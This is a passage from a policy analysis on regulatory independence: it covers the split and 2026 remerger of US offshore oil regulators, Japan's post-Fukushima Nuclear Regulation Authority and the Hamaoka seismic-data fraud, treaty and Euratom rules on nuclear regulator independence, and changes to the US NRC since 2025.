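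The accident record can say even less about whether the split worked, at least for the worst accidents. From 1975 to 2009 offshore operations in federal waters spilled about 121,000 barrels in total, according to Carrigan. Then one well spilled about 4.9 million. As a rough calculation, suppose that a blowout on that scale happens on average once in 36 years, which is how long it took from 1975. If the split had no effect whatever on the risk, the chance of getting through BSEE's nearly 15 years without another would still be e^(−15/36), or about 66 per cent. So the fact that there was no second Deepwater Horizon off the US coast is only weak evidence for the reform. (The rate itself rests on a single event, so it could be wrong by a large factor.)

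Less severe accidents are common enough to give a better measure of changes in risk. The regulator recorded 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009, or five to six a year. At that rate, if the risk halved, the drop should be clear over 15 years. But the count also depends on how many wells companies drill, how difficult those wells are and what the rules make companies report. A safety bureau that improved reporting might record more accidents as a result, as the British regulator did with minor gas leaks.

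### Carrigan's case against the conflict story

Christopher Carrigan, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that the regulator's competing duties explain the disaster. In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), he examines regulators that had duties besides regulation and were blamed for the financial crisis, the Gulf spill or Fukushima. He concludes that combining competing duties in one agency can sometimes be better than separating them.

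In his account, the royalty collectors at MMS already worked in a separate division in another state, so moving them into ONRR mostly changed their office's name. They had long been too isolated from the offshore division and from the bureau that handled leases on land, and the government lost royalties because they struggled to get production data from either. From 1986 to 2009 the GAO wrote 34 reports centred on revenue collection and seven on offshore management. Before the spill, congressional proposals to reorganise MMS aimed to fix this isolation by giving the agency more functions or tighter coordination, and none proposed breaking it up.

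The offshore division, in contrast, benefited from keeping its functions together. For example, MMS studied the rock beneath the seabed mainly to decide what to lease, but its regulators also used the studies to judge how companies should develop a field. Separate bureaus must arrange to share such work and can end up duplicating it or asking operators for the same information twice. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore regulation, goes further and calls the resulting fragmentation "a significant safety risk factor", arguing that leasing, permitting, inspection and research are too closely linked to divide safely.

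Carrigan attributes the weak oversight to what politicians and the public wanted rather than to the agency's structure. Between 1995 and 2009, every law Congress passed on offshore oil mainly encouraged exploration or raised more revenue. MMS staff testified at 41 congressional hearings from 1996 to 2009, excluding budget hearings. Only one gave serious attention to regulation, and it mostly concerned drilling on land. In a Gallup poll in early 2010, Americans who put economic growth ahead of the environment outnumbered those who put the environment first by 15 percentage points. A few weeks before the explosion, President Obama announced an expansion of offshore exploration and remarked that modern rigs "generally don't cause spills".

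The public's alarm faded quickly. In May 2010 Gallup found that more people prioritized the environment than economic growth, but by March 2011 those who preferred growth led by 18 points, a wider lead than before the spill. Carrigan thinks breaking up MMS was largely symbolic and may even have helped by satisfying the demand for action without locking in policies the country would soon regret.

The commission and Carrigan partly agree, since the commission also blamed political pressure, poor funding and a lack of expertise. They disagree about whether MMS's structure made the pressure worse. The commission thought an agency with both goals would give in to it more easily, while Carrigan thinks a separate safety agency would have faced much the same Congress, President and public.

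Carrigan gives strong evidence that the split changed little, but weaker evidence on whether there had been a conflict. Few people complained about one before 2010, but there was only one relevant hearing in 14 years, so few were looking for it. Inspectors under pressure from the leasing side might also have kept quiet. The offshore division could have been too willing to approve plans even if it benefited from shared data.

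His explanation also makes the part of the commission's proposal that Interior left out look more important. If the pressure comes from the White House and Congress, moving the safety staff to a new bureau under the same secretary will do little to protect them from it. A director whom the secretary cannot dismiss and a budget that comes from fees might do more, though Congress can still rewrite the law.

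Evidence from other countries offers some support for separating leasing from safety regulation. Britain and Norway had both done so before the spill, Norway by creating a separate safety regulator in 2004, and their offshore workers died at lower rates than US workers. But both countries also required each operator to show how it would manage its own risks, while US rules mostly prescribed equipment and procedures. Either practice, or the two together, might explain the lower death rates.

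### Putting leasing and safety back together

People had suggested reuniting BOEM and BSEE almost since the split, and the first Trump administration considered it. On 3 April 2026 the Department of the Interior (2026) announced that it would merge them into a Marine Minerals Administration. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum created the new agency on 10 July by signing Order 3451, which took effect at once.

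The order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, gives two main reasons. Burgum argued that the two bureaus duplicated leadership, computer systems and support staff while sharing much of their workforce. He also wrote that reviews of Deepwater Horizon had traced its root causes mainly to the companies' operations rather than to how MMS was organised. The stricter rules Interior had adopted since 2010 would stay in force.

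The first reason is fairly persuasive, given the 49 interdependencies, the shared offices and Carrigan's research. The second reason is less persuasive. The Oil Spill Commission traced the immediate causes of the blowout to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, but it also asked for "fundamental reform" of the structure of oversight. A regulator does not drill the well, so its failures will nearly always contribute to an accident through someone else's mistake. The commission listed nine decisions that had increased the risk at Macondo. The companies made all of them, but MMS had approved one, BP's plan to set a cement plug in seawater 3,000 feet below the sea floor.

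Burgum left ONRR out of the merger to avoid "any future potential conflicts of interest" over revenue. This concedes part of the commission's argument, but it is not clear why the same concern would not apply to the leasing staff, who run the auctions that bring the revenue in. A single Gulf sale in June 2012 drew $1.7 billion in high bids. The merged agency will also have many more auctions to run, because a recent law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet over the coming decades (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*).

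The industry welcomed the merger. Erik Milito of the National Ocean Industries Association, a trade group, told the *Oil & Gas Journal* (2026) that two overlapping agencies administering the same law could understandably cause "inconsistencies and delays". In remarks relayed by his firm, Holland & Knight (2026), energy lawyer Jim Noe rejected the idea that oil companies had pushed for the change and said the proposal had been "floating around in the ether" since 2011. Both are probably right about the inefficiency. But a company waiting for a permit also experiences a safety objection as a delay, so a faster agency could be better coordinated or more deferential to industry.

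The Natural Resources Defense Council, in *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, said the merger would invite the return of MMS's ethics problems and regulatory capture. The commission's lead investigator called the plan "exceedingly reckless". Walter Cruickshank, a longtime offshore regulator, was less worried and thought the new agency could still focus on safety if Interior designed it properly.

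*Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (Stevenson, 2026) reported in April that members of Congress disagreed about the plan and that several senators had not heard of it. On 8 July, two days before Burgum signed the order, four Democrats asked the GAO to investigate whether Interior was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety. The GAO confirmed that it had received the request and was deciding whether to investigate.

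The letter also questioned staff cuts. The administration proposed reducing the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 per cent while giving the new agency more work on seabed minerals, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), a news article reposted by the office of Jared Huffman, one of the four. A House spending bill would cut BSEE's funding by 11 per cent. Burgum told a hearing in May that he wanted "more inspectors" and planned to centralise support staff instead. He could cut staff and still add inspectors if the cuts fell on administrators, so the number of inspectors over the next few years will be a better guide to safety oversight than total staff numbers.

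Interior has merged the bureaus before deciding the most important question, how independent the safety staff should be. Order 3451 gives the agency's director nine months to settle its structure, including "clear internal lines of authority" for safety and environmental enforcement. The director must also report to the secretary within a year on improvements to inspection. If the safety staff get their own chief, budget and right to refuse a permit, they might be better protected than BSEE's staff were. If they report to a manager who also has sales targets, they will be in the same position as MMS's inspectors in 2010.

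The new agency's early announcements have mostly concerned development. On 3 August, Interior proposed through the agency to revise the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, presenting the change as part of "American Energy Dominance", according to *Oil & Gas Online*. On its page about the *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, Interior had promised no regulatory rollbacks, though a separate rulemaking can loosen a rule without formally breaking that promise. The agency also scheduled its first seabed mining auction, near American Samoa, for 19 November. *The Maritime Executive* reported that the environmental law group Earthjustice had sued to block it.

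In September President Trump ordered the agency to make it easier for oil companies to leave disused platforms on the seabed as artificial reefs, which can roughly halve disposal costs (*Legal 500*, 2026). This again combines both roles, because the agency must offer operators a cheaper option and also judge which platforms are safe enough to qualify.

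## Japan's new nuclear regulator after Fukushima

In 2012 Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed a law moving nuclear safety oversight from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) to a new commission, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). Congress never wrote the separation of the US offshore regulator into law. The NRA has used its independence to refuse one reactor permission to operate and to keep others shut for years. It also accepted falsified earthquake data from a power company and learned of the fraud only from a tip.

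### Safety inside the ministry

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the regulator inside METI, had licensed and inspected Japan's reactors since 2001. Officials routinely moved between NISA and the ministry's nuclear promotion offices, so an official who was strict with a power company one year might need its cooperation on a new reactor the next. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a small body in the Cabinet Office, was supposed to check NISA's work but had little enforcement power.

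After the accident the Diet set up its own inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), which interviewed more than 1,100 people. It reported in July 2012 that the disaster was "manmade" and that the government, the regulators and Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the plant's owner, had colluded. The commission described the relationship between the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) and the companies as regulatory capture. NISA ignored several requests for evidence, and NAIIC had to use its legal powers to get it.

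By 2006, NISA and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami high enough to reach the plant's ground level could cut off all its electricity. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this, but gave no specific instruction to fix it. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO asked a civil engineering society to study the question further, and told NISA about the estimate only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. NISA could not have acted on the estimate before then, but it could have asked TEPCO for one during the previous five years.

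NAIIC also found that the Nuclear Safety Commission had told companies they did not need to plan for a long loss of all power, and had then asked them to write the justification. In July 2011, Chubu Electric Power, which owns the Hamaoka plant, said NISA had asked it in 2007 to arrange for local people to ask favourable questions at a government symposium about the plant. Chubu said it had declined.

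These episodes are better evidence of regulatory capture than anything the Oil Spill Commission found about rig inspections at the Minerals Management Service. It is less certain whether a stricter regulator would have prevented the meltdowns. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the state did not have to pay damages, reasoning that a seawall built to TEPCO's 2008 estimate would probably not have kept out the much larger tsunami of 2011.

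### The 2012 design

The government first proposed a safety agency under the Ministry of the Environment, but opposition parties wanted something stronger. In June 2012, two weeks before NAIIC reported, the Diet passed a law creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) as an "Article 3 commission". Article 3 of Japan's law on government organisation lets such a body make rules and decisions independently. The NRA is attached to the Ministry of the Environment for administrative purposes, but the minister cannot direct its decisions.

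The prime minister appoints the chair and four other commissioners for five-year terms, with the consent of both houses of the Diet, and cannot dismiss them for an unwelcome decision. The government used an exception in the law to appoint the first five without that consent in September 2012, while politicians argued over the chairman's past work in the nuclear establishment. The Diet approved them the following February.

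A "no-return rule" stops NRA staff from going back to the offices that promote nuclear power, although the law allowed exceptions for the first five years. The rule is meant to give officials less reason to please METI, since they will never work there again. It does not restrict where staff come from, and most of the NRA's first employees came from NISA. In 2014 the NRA absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), an expert body that had carried out tests and computer analyses for NISA.

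The Diet also gave the NRA the power to apply new requirements to old reactors and shut those that did not comply. NISA had lacked clear power to do this. Companies had resisted new rules partly because admitting that an old reactor needed improvement could help residents who were suing to close it.

### Approvals and refusals

The NRA's new standards took effect in July 2013. Each operator had to re-estimate the strongest earthquake and highest tsunami its site could face, and add equipment for cooling a reactor after a severe accident. Important buildings could not stand above an active fault. Operators needed the NRA's approval under these standards before restarting a reactor, and a company that could not get it earned nothing from that reactor.

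The NRA gave its first approval to the Sendai plant in south-western Japan in 2014. By 2026 operators had restarted 15 reactors, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026*. The NRA has formally refused approval for one reactor, Tsuruga 2 on the Sea of Japan coast. In November 2024 it concluded that the operator, Japan Atomic Power, had not ruled out an active fault beneath the reactor building. Japan Atomic Power had also rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its application without telling the NRA. Officials noticed in 2020, and the review stopped for long periods while the company sorted out its records.

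The fifteen-to-one ratio leaves out companies that gave up before the NRA could refuse them, so it may make the regulator look more lenient than it is. *Chubu Electric president and chair resign over falsified quake-safety data* (Business Day, 2026) reports, using NRA figures, that more than 20 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident are being scrapped. Ten of those are at TEPCO's two Fukushima plants, and some others were old. For the rest, the cost of meeting the new standards was probably part of the reason.

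The NRA has also acted against large operators. In 2015 it told the science minister to find a new operator for Monju, an experimental reactor run by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, and the government decided to scrap the reactor a year later. In 2021 the NRA barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the world's largest, after failures in security against intruders. The ban lasted until December 2023, and TEPCO did not restart a reactor there until January 2026.

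The NRA's enforcement of another post-Fukushima rule is more mixed. Operators must build a separate facility from which staff can cool the reactor remotely after a terrorist attack, and must finish it within five years of the construction plan's approval. Sendai 1 missed its deadline in 2020 and had to shut until the facility was ready. But by February 2026 operators had missed the deadline at 11 of 12 reactors, according to The Japan News' *NRA Looks to Review Deadline for N-Plants to Install Anti-Terrorism Facilities* (2026), and the NRA decided to reconsider the time limit. One option was to start the five years when the plant began commercial operation.

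The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said the aim was to "improve the current situation, not deregulate", and that a regulator should not enforce rules nobody could meet. The deadline may have been unrealistic, since nearly everybody missed it. Operators may also build more slowly if they expect the NRA to give way. The Sendai shutdown was useful partly because it gave them reason not to expect that.

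### The argument over reactor lifetimes

The government put more strain on the NRA's independence from METI when it wanted old reactors to run longer. After Fukushima, the Diet had written a 40-year limit into the reactor safety law, with a single extension of up to 20 years if the NRA agreed. Politicians had described extensions as rare exceptions, but the NRA approved one after another. Mitsuta (2026) complains about this in *劣化する原子力規制* ("Deteriorating nuclear regulation"), a presentation for the environmental group FoE Japan.

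In 2022 the government proposed that time a reactor spent shut for safety reviews should not count towards its operating limit. That December the NRA's secretariat admitted that its officials had met METI officials seven times between July and September, before the commissioners began to discuss the question in public. The two bodies had good reason to talk, because their laws were about to change. However, the NRA published records of its meetings with power companies but did not routinely do so for meetings with METI, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had settled the matter in advance.

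The commissioners approved a new scheme in February 2023 by four votes to one, an unusual split. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against it, arguing that no new scientific finding called for the change and that it would not make reactors safer. Two of the four who voted in favour complained that the decision was rushed. The Diet then moved the limit on reactors' operating life from the safety law to the electricity law, which METI administers. The NRA still has to approve a reactor's condition after 30 years and at least every ten years after that.

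The majority's position was coherent, since how long a country wants to use its reactors is partly a question of energy policy, and a well-maintained 45-year-old reactor may be safer than a neglected 25-year-old one. But anyone can check a reactor's age without trusting the operator. The NRA gave up a crude rule that was hard to cheat, and now relies more on judgements about technical evidence, most of which the operator supplies.

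### Staff and meetings

In *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC) examined government records of people on loan to the NRA from private employers. It found that their number had grown considerably since 2012 and that some came from companies the NRA regulates or from those companies' contractors. They worked in the licensing departments and regional offices as well as in research. CNIC, which opposes nuclear power, accepted that the proportion was "not particularly high" in a staff of 1,064. Government rules bar people on loan from work connected with their own employer. The records are evidence of a risk to the NRA's independence, but they do not identify a decision that anyone improperly influenced.

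The commissioners' careers are even weaker evidence. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Profile of Commissioners* (2025) shows that one of the five had worked for a power company, Shikoku Electric, for less than two years around 1990. Another came from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which the NRA regulates. The first chairman had spent much of his career at that agency or its predecessor, but the NRA took action against the agency's Monju reactor while he was in charge.

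Mitsuta thinks the NRA is too close to the industry in its daily work. She says it meets the industry's safety association repeatedly and never meets critical experts or citizens' groups. In fiscal 2025 commissioners did hold two exchanges with local representatives near nuclear plants, though these may not be the kind of meeting she meant.

Her more serious criticism is that reviewers start from the operator's own assessment and do not check the data beneath it. Her example is Takahama 1, an old reactor whose owner, Kansai Electric, tests metal samples from inside the vessel to see how brittle radiation has made the vessel. She cites a citizens' group suing over the reactor, and the group says the NRA approved the assessment without looking at the original data. The group has an interest in the case, but Hamaoka has since given the general criticism much more support.

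### Hamaoka

The Hamaoka nuclear plant is about 200 kilometres from Tokyo, on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough. Its reactors have been shut since 2011. To restart units 3 and 4, Chubu Electric had to estimate the strongest shaking the site could experience, because the reactors and their equipment must withstand it. A lower estimate can make the work cheaper and quicker.

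Chubu Electric told the NRA that it had calculated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to their average as the "representative wave". Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) describes how Chubu's staff instead chose a wave they liked and then picked 19 others that would put it near the average. The company asked a contractor to select favourable data from more than 1,000 candidates, and in some cases nearly 30,000, according to *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026), a Jiji Press report carried by Adnkronos.

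| Date | Inside Chubu Electric | At the NRA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Falsification has begun by this year | The NRA opens in September |
| 2014–15 | The company applies to restart units 4 and 3 | Reviews begin |
| 2019 and 2021 | Whistleblowers raise concerns, and senior managers dismiss them | Reviews continue |
| September 2023 | | The NRA accepts an estimate of 1,200 gal |
| February 2025 | | A tip reaches the NRA |
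| From May 2025 | The company rewrites 69 of the 225 data sets at issue | Officials hold hearings |
| Late December 2025 | | The NRA suspends the review |
| January 2026 | The company discloses the problem and appoints outside investigators | |

(A gal is a unit of acceleration, and 1,200 gal is about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity.)

An invented example shows why the reviewers could miss this. Suppose a computer produces 1,000 possible waves whose strength averages 100, with a standard deviation of 15. If the company draws 20 at random, their average will nearly always fall between 93 and 107, because the standard error is 15/√20, or about 3.4. But about 90 of the 1,000 waves will have a strength of 80 or less, so a company that wants a wave of strength 80 can easily assemble a set of 20 with that average and choose its preferred wave as the representative. The reviewers would still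 receive 20 waves and a representative close to their average, as the method requires.

Those 20 waves could look normal, because the evidence is in the 980 that the company left out. But a reviewer who ran the same model and drew a new set of 20 would almost certainly get an average near 100, about six standard errors above the company's. The NRA could have become suspicious without repeating the whole assessment, though it would have needed the company's model and the staff to run it. This check would not have caught false information about the faults themselves.

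The NRA's independence did not help it find this flaw, because a regulator inside METI would have received the same 20 waves. In the d × r × a model from earlier, the NRA had a good chance of reporting a flaw honestly and of getting its report acted on, but its chance of detecting this one without a tip was close to zero. Five years before the Hamaoka tip, the NRA had caught Japan Atomic Power rewriting its geological records, which was a good reason to check what other companies left out of their applications.

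Strict regulation may also have increased the temptation to cheat. The outside investigators found that Chubu Electric's top managers had made an early restart a key business target and had harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the application when the review dragged on. Business Day reported that the managers were not directly linked to the manipulation. Still, the team faced schedule pressure similar to that at NASA, although here the company set the deadline and the delay came from a regulator it could not overrule. Stricter oversight will tempt some operators to cheat if deceiving the regulator does not also become harder.

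Once the NRA had the tip, it could use its legal powers to question Chubu Electric, stop the review and keep the reactors shut, whatever METI thought about the electricity supply. But the investigation still depended on records that the company held. After the hearings began, the company gathered data connected with the selection and rewrote it. In July 2026 Yamanaka said the NRA suspected a cover-up, and the agency began investigating whether executives had been involved.

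### The outcome by late 2026

The outside investigators, a committee of lawyers appointed by the company, reported in September that they had found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 assessments under suspicion. The president and the chairman resigned, and Chubu Electric withdrew both applications. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reported the committee's finding that senior managers had dismissed whistleblowers' earlier warnings. Those warnings came four to six years before the NRA heard of the problem, so a better route from the company's staff to the regulator might have saved years of review.

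Chubu Electric is the first company to withdraw an application because of its own misconduct, NRA officials told Jiji Press for *中部電、さらなる困難直面＝再稼働計画、完全白紙化* ("Chubu Electric faces further difficulties"). If it applies again, the review will start from the beginning. The company would probably be unable to add the lost years to the reactors' 60-year limit, since the new law excludes shutdowns for which the operator is responsible. Unit 3 is already 39 years old, so losing those years could cost the company more than a fine. The new president, Minoru Yasui, said in October that the company would consider reapplying once it had recalculated the earthquake estimates and regained some trust.

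Later that month a district court rejected a lawsuit that residents had brought against the plant in 2011. It reasoned that the case had lost its purpose because the NRA was now unlikely to approve a restart, and it did not rule on whether the plant was safe (*Court Finds Hamaoka Reactor Restart Unlikely after Scandal*). In November METI ordered Chubu Electric to improve its operations, and the company submitted a plan on the 26th. METI promotes nuclear power, but it was also demanding better compliance from a nuclear operator because it supervises the electricity business.

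The NRA has resisted the most direct way to catch errors and fraud in operators' figures, which is to run its own analyses. Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of the Diet, asked it to do so on 24 November, and it refused, according to *規制委が独自解析を* (2026) in his party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata. JNES used to run such checks for NISA. They would take scarce specialists away from other reviews, and operators might come to rely on the regulator to find their mistakes. But the NRA could check a few results chosen at random, without warning, which would take much less work than repeating every calculation and would make fraud riskier.

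### What foreign reviewers found

The NRA has invited review teams from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), made up of foreign experts who compare a regulator's work with international standards. After the first visit, in January 2016, the IAEA (2016) reported that the NRA had shown independence and transparency but needed more technical competence. Its inspectors also had too little freedom. The team's leader, Philippe Jamet, said they should be able to go anywhere in any plant at any time (Claims Journal, 2016). An earlier IAEA team had raised the same problem in 2007, when NISA was the regulator, but Japan had not acted on it. The NRA overhauled its inspections after the 2016 review.

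The latest team, made up of 18 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff, visited from 26 January to 6 February 2026, three weeks after Chubu Electric's disclosure. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA)'s summary of its annual report, the team said the NRA has clear leadership, focuses on safety and on effective and efficient regulation, and makes decisions transparently. The team also singled out the joint meetings at which the NRA and the operators review their emergency drills. The IAEA sent its full report in May.

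The NRA itself selected this praise of its work. Even taken at face value, the praise is about how the NRA makes decisions, and a team that interviews officials and watches inspections for two weeks is unlikely to discover that an operator has been choosing which earthquake waves to use.

Politicians have used the IAEA's advice to argue for lighter rules. In June 2026 a ruling-party panel called for a "graded approach", under which the NRA would give most attention to the greatest risks, and for longer intervals between periodic inspections where risk assessments allowed it. An IAEA mission had already raised the graded approach, according to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association. The approach could free NRA staff to check raw data, but the operators produce many of the risk assessments that the NRA would use to decide which inspections can wait.

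## The international legal duty to keep nuclear regulators independent

Japan already had an international duty to separate nuclear regulation from nuclear promotion when the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down. The duty comes from the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted at a conference in Vienna in June 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl disaster. Japan sat on the drafting committee, according to the IAEA's record of the conference, and later joined the treaty. But it kept its regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until 2012.

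An IAEA safety standard and a directive that binds the members of the European Union build on the convention and give more detail about what independence involves.

### What the texts require

Article 8 of the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires each state to have a regulator with adequate authority, competence, money and staff. Article 8(2) also requires "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any other organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Where the state owns the power company, the regulator must therefore be separate from that company as well as from the officials who want more reactors.

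The Convention on Nuclear Safety binds every state that ratifies it, but it does not define the "effective" separation that Article 8(2) requires. Its preamble describes a commitment to safety principles rather than detailed standards. Because Article 8(2) separates functions rather than organisations, a government can plausibly claim to comply while one ministry houses both the regulator and the body that promotes nuclear power. The article also has no rule on who appoints the regulator's head or when a government may dismiss them.

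The IAEA standard GSR Part 1 covers the legal framework for safety in general. Its Requirement 4 makes the government responsible for ensuring that the regulator is "effectively independent" in its safety decisions. This is broader than the treaty wording because it also covers pressure on a regulator that is already separate from the energy ministry, such as pressure from a finance minister worried about electricity prices. Under the standard, the regulator should also have enough competent staff and money, and be able to report on safety and deal directly with foreign regulators. The IAEA gives further advice in a companion guide, *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (2018).

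GSR Part 1 binds the IAEA in its own operations, and it binds states in projects that the IAEA assists. Otherwise, states follow it voluntarily.

The European directive is a law under Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community. Its 2009 version, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2008)790*, required member states to keep the regulator functionally separate from promoters of nuclear energy "in order to ensure effective independence". A government that had drawn up a separate organisation chart could argue that it had complied. After Fukushima, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014) made effective independence itself the duty, and made functional separation part of the first of six conditions for achieving it.

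Under that first condition, the regulator must also not seek or take instructions from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy. It must base its decisions on robust and transparent safety requirements. It must have its own budget and control how it is spent, employ enough qualified staff, and have procedures for dealing with conflicts of interest. It must be able to publish safety information without clearance, unless publication would harm an overriding interest such as security.

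Even this list, like the convention, does not give the regulator's leaders fixed terms or protect them from dismissal. The ban on instructions covers only bodies concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy, so a government could dispute whether it covers a prime minister's office.

### A regulator under a minister

Nearly every regulator answers to a minister or parliament for its budget and legal powers, and the IAEA standard allows this. The regulator's independence depends on which of its decisions the minister can influence.

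Suppose inspectors find corrosion in a reactor's cooling pipes in January, when electricity is scarce, and the energy minister wants the reactor to run until spring. An effectively independent regulator can pay for tests from its own budget and have its own engineers interpret them. It can then order a shutdown and publish the results without showing the minister a draft. The minister can still decide that the country should build more reactors, since the directive's preamble allows "general policy guidelines", but that allowance would not cover a guideline declaring this reactor safe enough.

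The four protections in this example (money, staff, the power to decide and the freedom to publish) are not equally secure in the texts. The directive calls for "appropriate" funding, but the government that pays the regulator also judges what is appropriate. According to the directive's preamble, nuclear specialists are scarce and may move between the industry and the regulator. The directive therefore requires safeguards against conflicts of interest, but it does not go as far as Japan's rule against returning to the promotion offices.

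The directive does surprisingly little to guarantee regulators the power to decide. Member states must let the regulator "propose or carry out" enforcement, so in the January example, a regulator that could only recommend a shutdown to the minister might satisfy the directive. Such a regulator depends heavily on its freedom to publish its recommendations, because otherwise nobody outside would learn that the minister had overruled it, and the minister would not have to defend the choice.

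### Checking whether states comply

The convention relies on states to review one another. Before each review meeting, every member state submits a report on how it has carried out each obligation, which the others read and can ask it to explain. The convention allows at most three years between meetings. The pandemic delayed the eighth meeting, however, and states held it jointly with the ninth in 2023, six years after the seventh.

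States keep the debates at these meetings confidential. They publish a summary but must adopt it by consensus, so a state can block criticism of itself. If states disagree about what the convention requires, Article 29 only obliges them to consult one another at a meeting. The convention has no court, fines or procedure for expelling a member. The IAEA serves as the secretariat and does not judge whether a state has complied. Its inspectors have a formal right to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but no such right to check reactor safety.

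The drafters chose this weak enforcement. The preamble calls the treaty an "incentive Convention" and places responsibility for nuclear safety on the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. Governments probably would not have accepted binding inspections of their regulators in 1994. Confidentiality may encourage officials to admit problems that they would hide from newspapers. But it also keeps citizens from learning that foreign regulators doubt the independence of the domestic regulator, and those citizens are best placed to put pressure on the government.

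IAEA review missions, like those that visited Japan in 2016 and 2026, look more closely. The IAEA (2024) review report on the United Kingdom, for instance, has a section on the establishment and independence of the regulator. Their main weakness is that the host decides whether to invite them and whether to act on their advice. The Euratom directive partly corrects this by requiring EU members to invite an international review at least once every ten years, and promptly after an accident that calls for off-site protective measures. The regular review only has to cover "relevant segments" of the national system, which gives governments some choice over what the reviewers see.

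The European Commission can sue a member state that fails to apply the EU directive, and the EU's Court of Justice can eventually fine that state. The Commission can also catch problems earlier, because member states must send it their draft nuclear safety laws, according to Euratom's report to the convention's review meeting.

A court can readily find that a national law lacks a required clause, but it is much less likely to learn that a minister has phoned the regulator's head to tell them to hurry up. The Commission may not hear of the call either. The European Commission (2022) checked article by article how states had applied the directive, but relied mainly on the states' own 2020 reports. The 2014 amendments had cut back this reporting to reduce the administrative burden, and they set no deadline for a report after 2020. The Commission therefore faces the same difficulty as a safety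 inspector who sees only what the operator chooses to submit.

### The United States since 2025

The United States separated nuclear promotion from safety regulation 20 years before the convention. The Atomic Energy Commission did both jobs until 1974, when Congress broke it up and gave licensing and safety standards to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Department of Energy now promotes nuclear power.

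Congress also tried to protect the NRC's five commissioners from the president. They served five-year terms, with one ending each year. No more than three could belong to one party, and the president could remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. If nobody left early, a president who took office in January 2025 would not have filled three of the five seats until mid-2027.

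On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14300* (2025), which told the NRC to reorganise, cut its staff and write deadlines into its rules. The agency must decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on whether an existing one may keep running within one year. The White House's text of the order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, requires that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". In its licensing work the agency must weigh safety alongside the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security.

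The administration had a serious complaint. According to Power Magazine, the order noted that the government had authorised 133 civilian reactors for construction between 1954 and 1978, but that only two new ones had entered commercial operation since. High construction costs and changes in demand could also explain the slowdown, but a regulator that blocks good reactors does harm too. The White House presented the new mission as directed by Congress, which had changed the NRC's mission in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to put more weight on efficiency and on the benefits of nuclear power.

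It is debatable whether the order breaches Article 8(2). Read literally, the article requires the regulator to be separate from any *other* body that promotes nuclear energy, and the Department of Energy is still a different agency. But that separation achieves much less if the regulator must itself help promote nuclear power. The deadlines are easier to defend, because a regulator can still refuse an application within them. They become a problem if staff cuts leave too few people to finish the analysis, since officials must then either refuse a licence that the White House wants or approve it on less evidence.

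A clearer conflict could arise over Article 15 of the convention, which requires states to keep radiation exposure from nuclear plants "as low as reasonably achievable". Power Magazine reported that the order told the NRC to replace that standard with "science-based" limits. If the NRC's new rules dropped the standard without an equivalent replacement, other states would have a specific text to cite, which they lack on independence.

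In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whom he had appointed in his first term. No president had fired a member of the commission before. Hanson had publicly criticised an earlier order intended to bring independent agencies under White House control (The Washington Times, 2025). He said the president had removed him "without cause, contrary to existing law" (Washington Examiner, *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

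The American Nuclear Society, which represents professionals in the industry, also objected, saying in a statement carried by Energy Central that arbitrary removals created regulatory uncertainty and could delay new reactors. Supporters of nuclear power have reason to want a credible regulator, because its approval reassures investors and foreign customers. That incentive may restrain a government more than anything in the convention, but only if customers notice when a regulator is no longer credible.

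A year later, on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) removed much of the legal basis for Hanson's complaint. Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The president had fired her because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The Court held, six to three, that Congress could not restrict his power to fire her. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that officials who exercise executive power act for the president, and that the president must be able to remove them so that he can answer to the voters for what they do.

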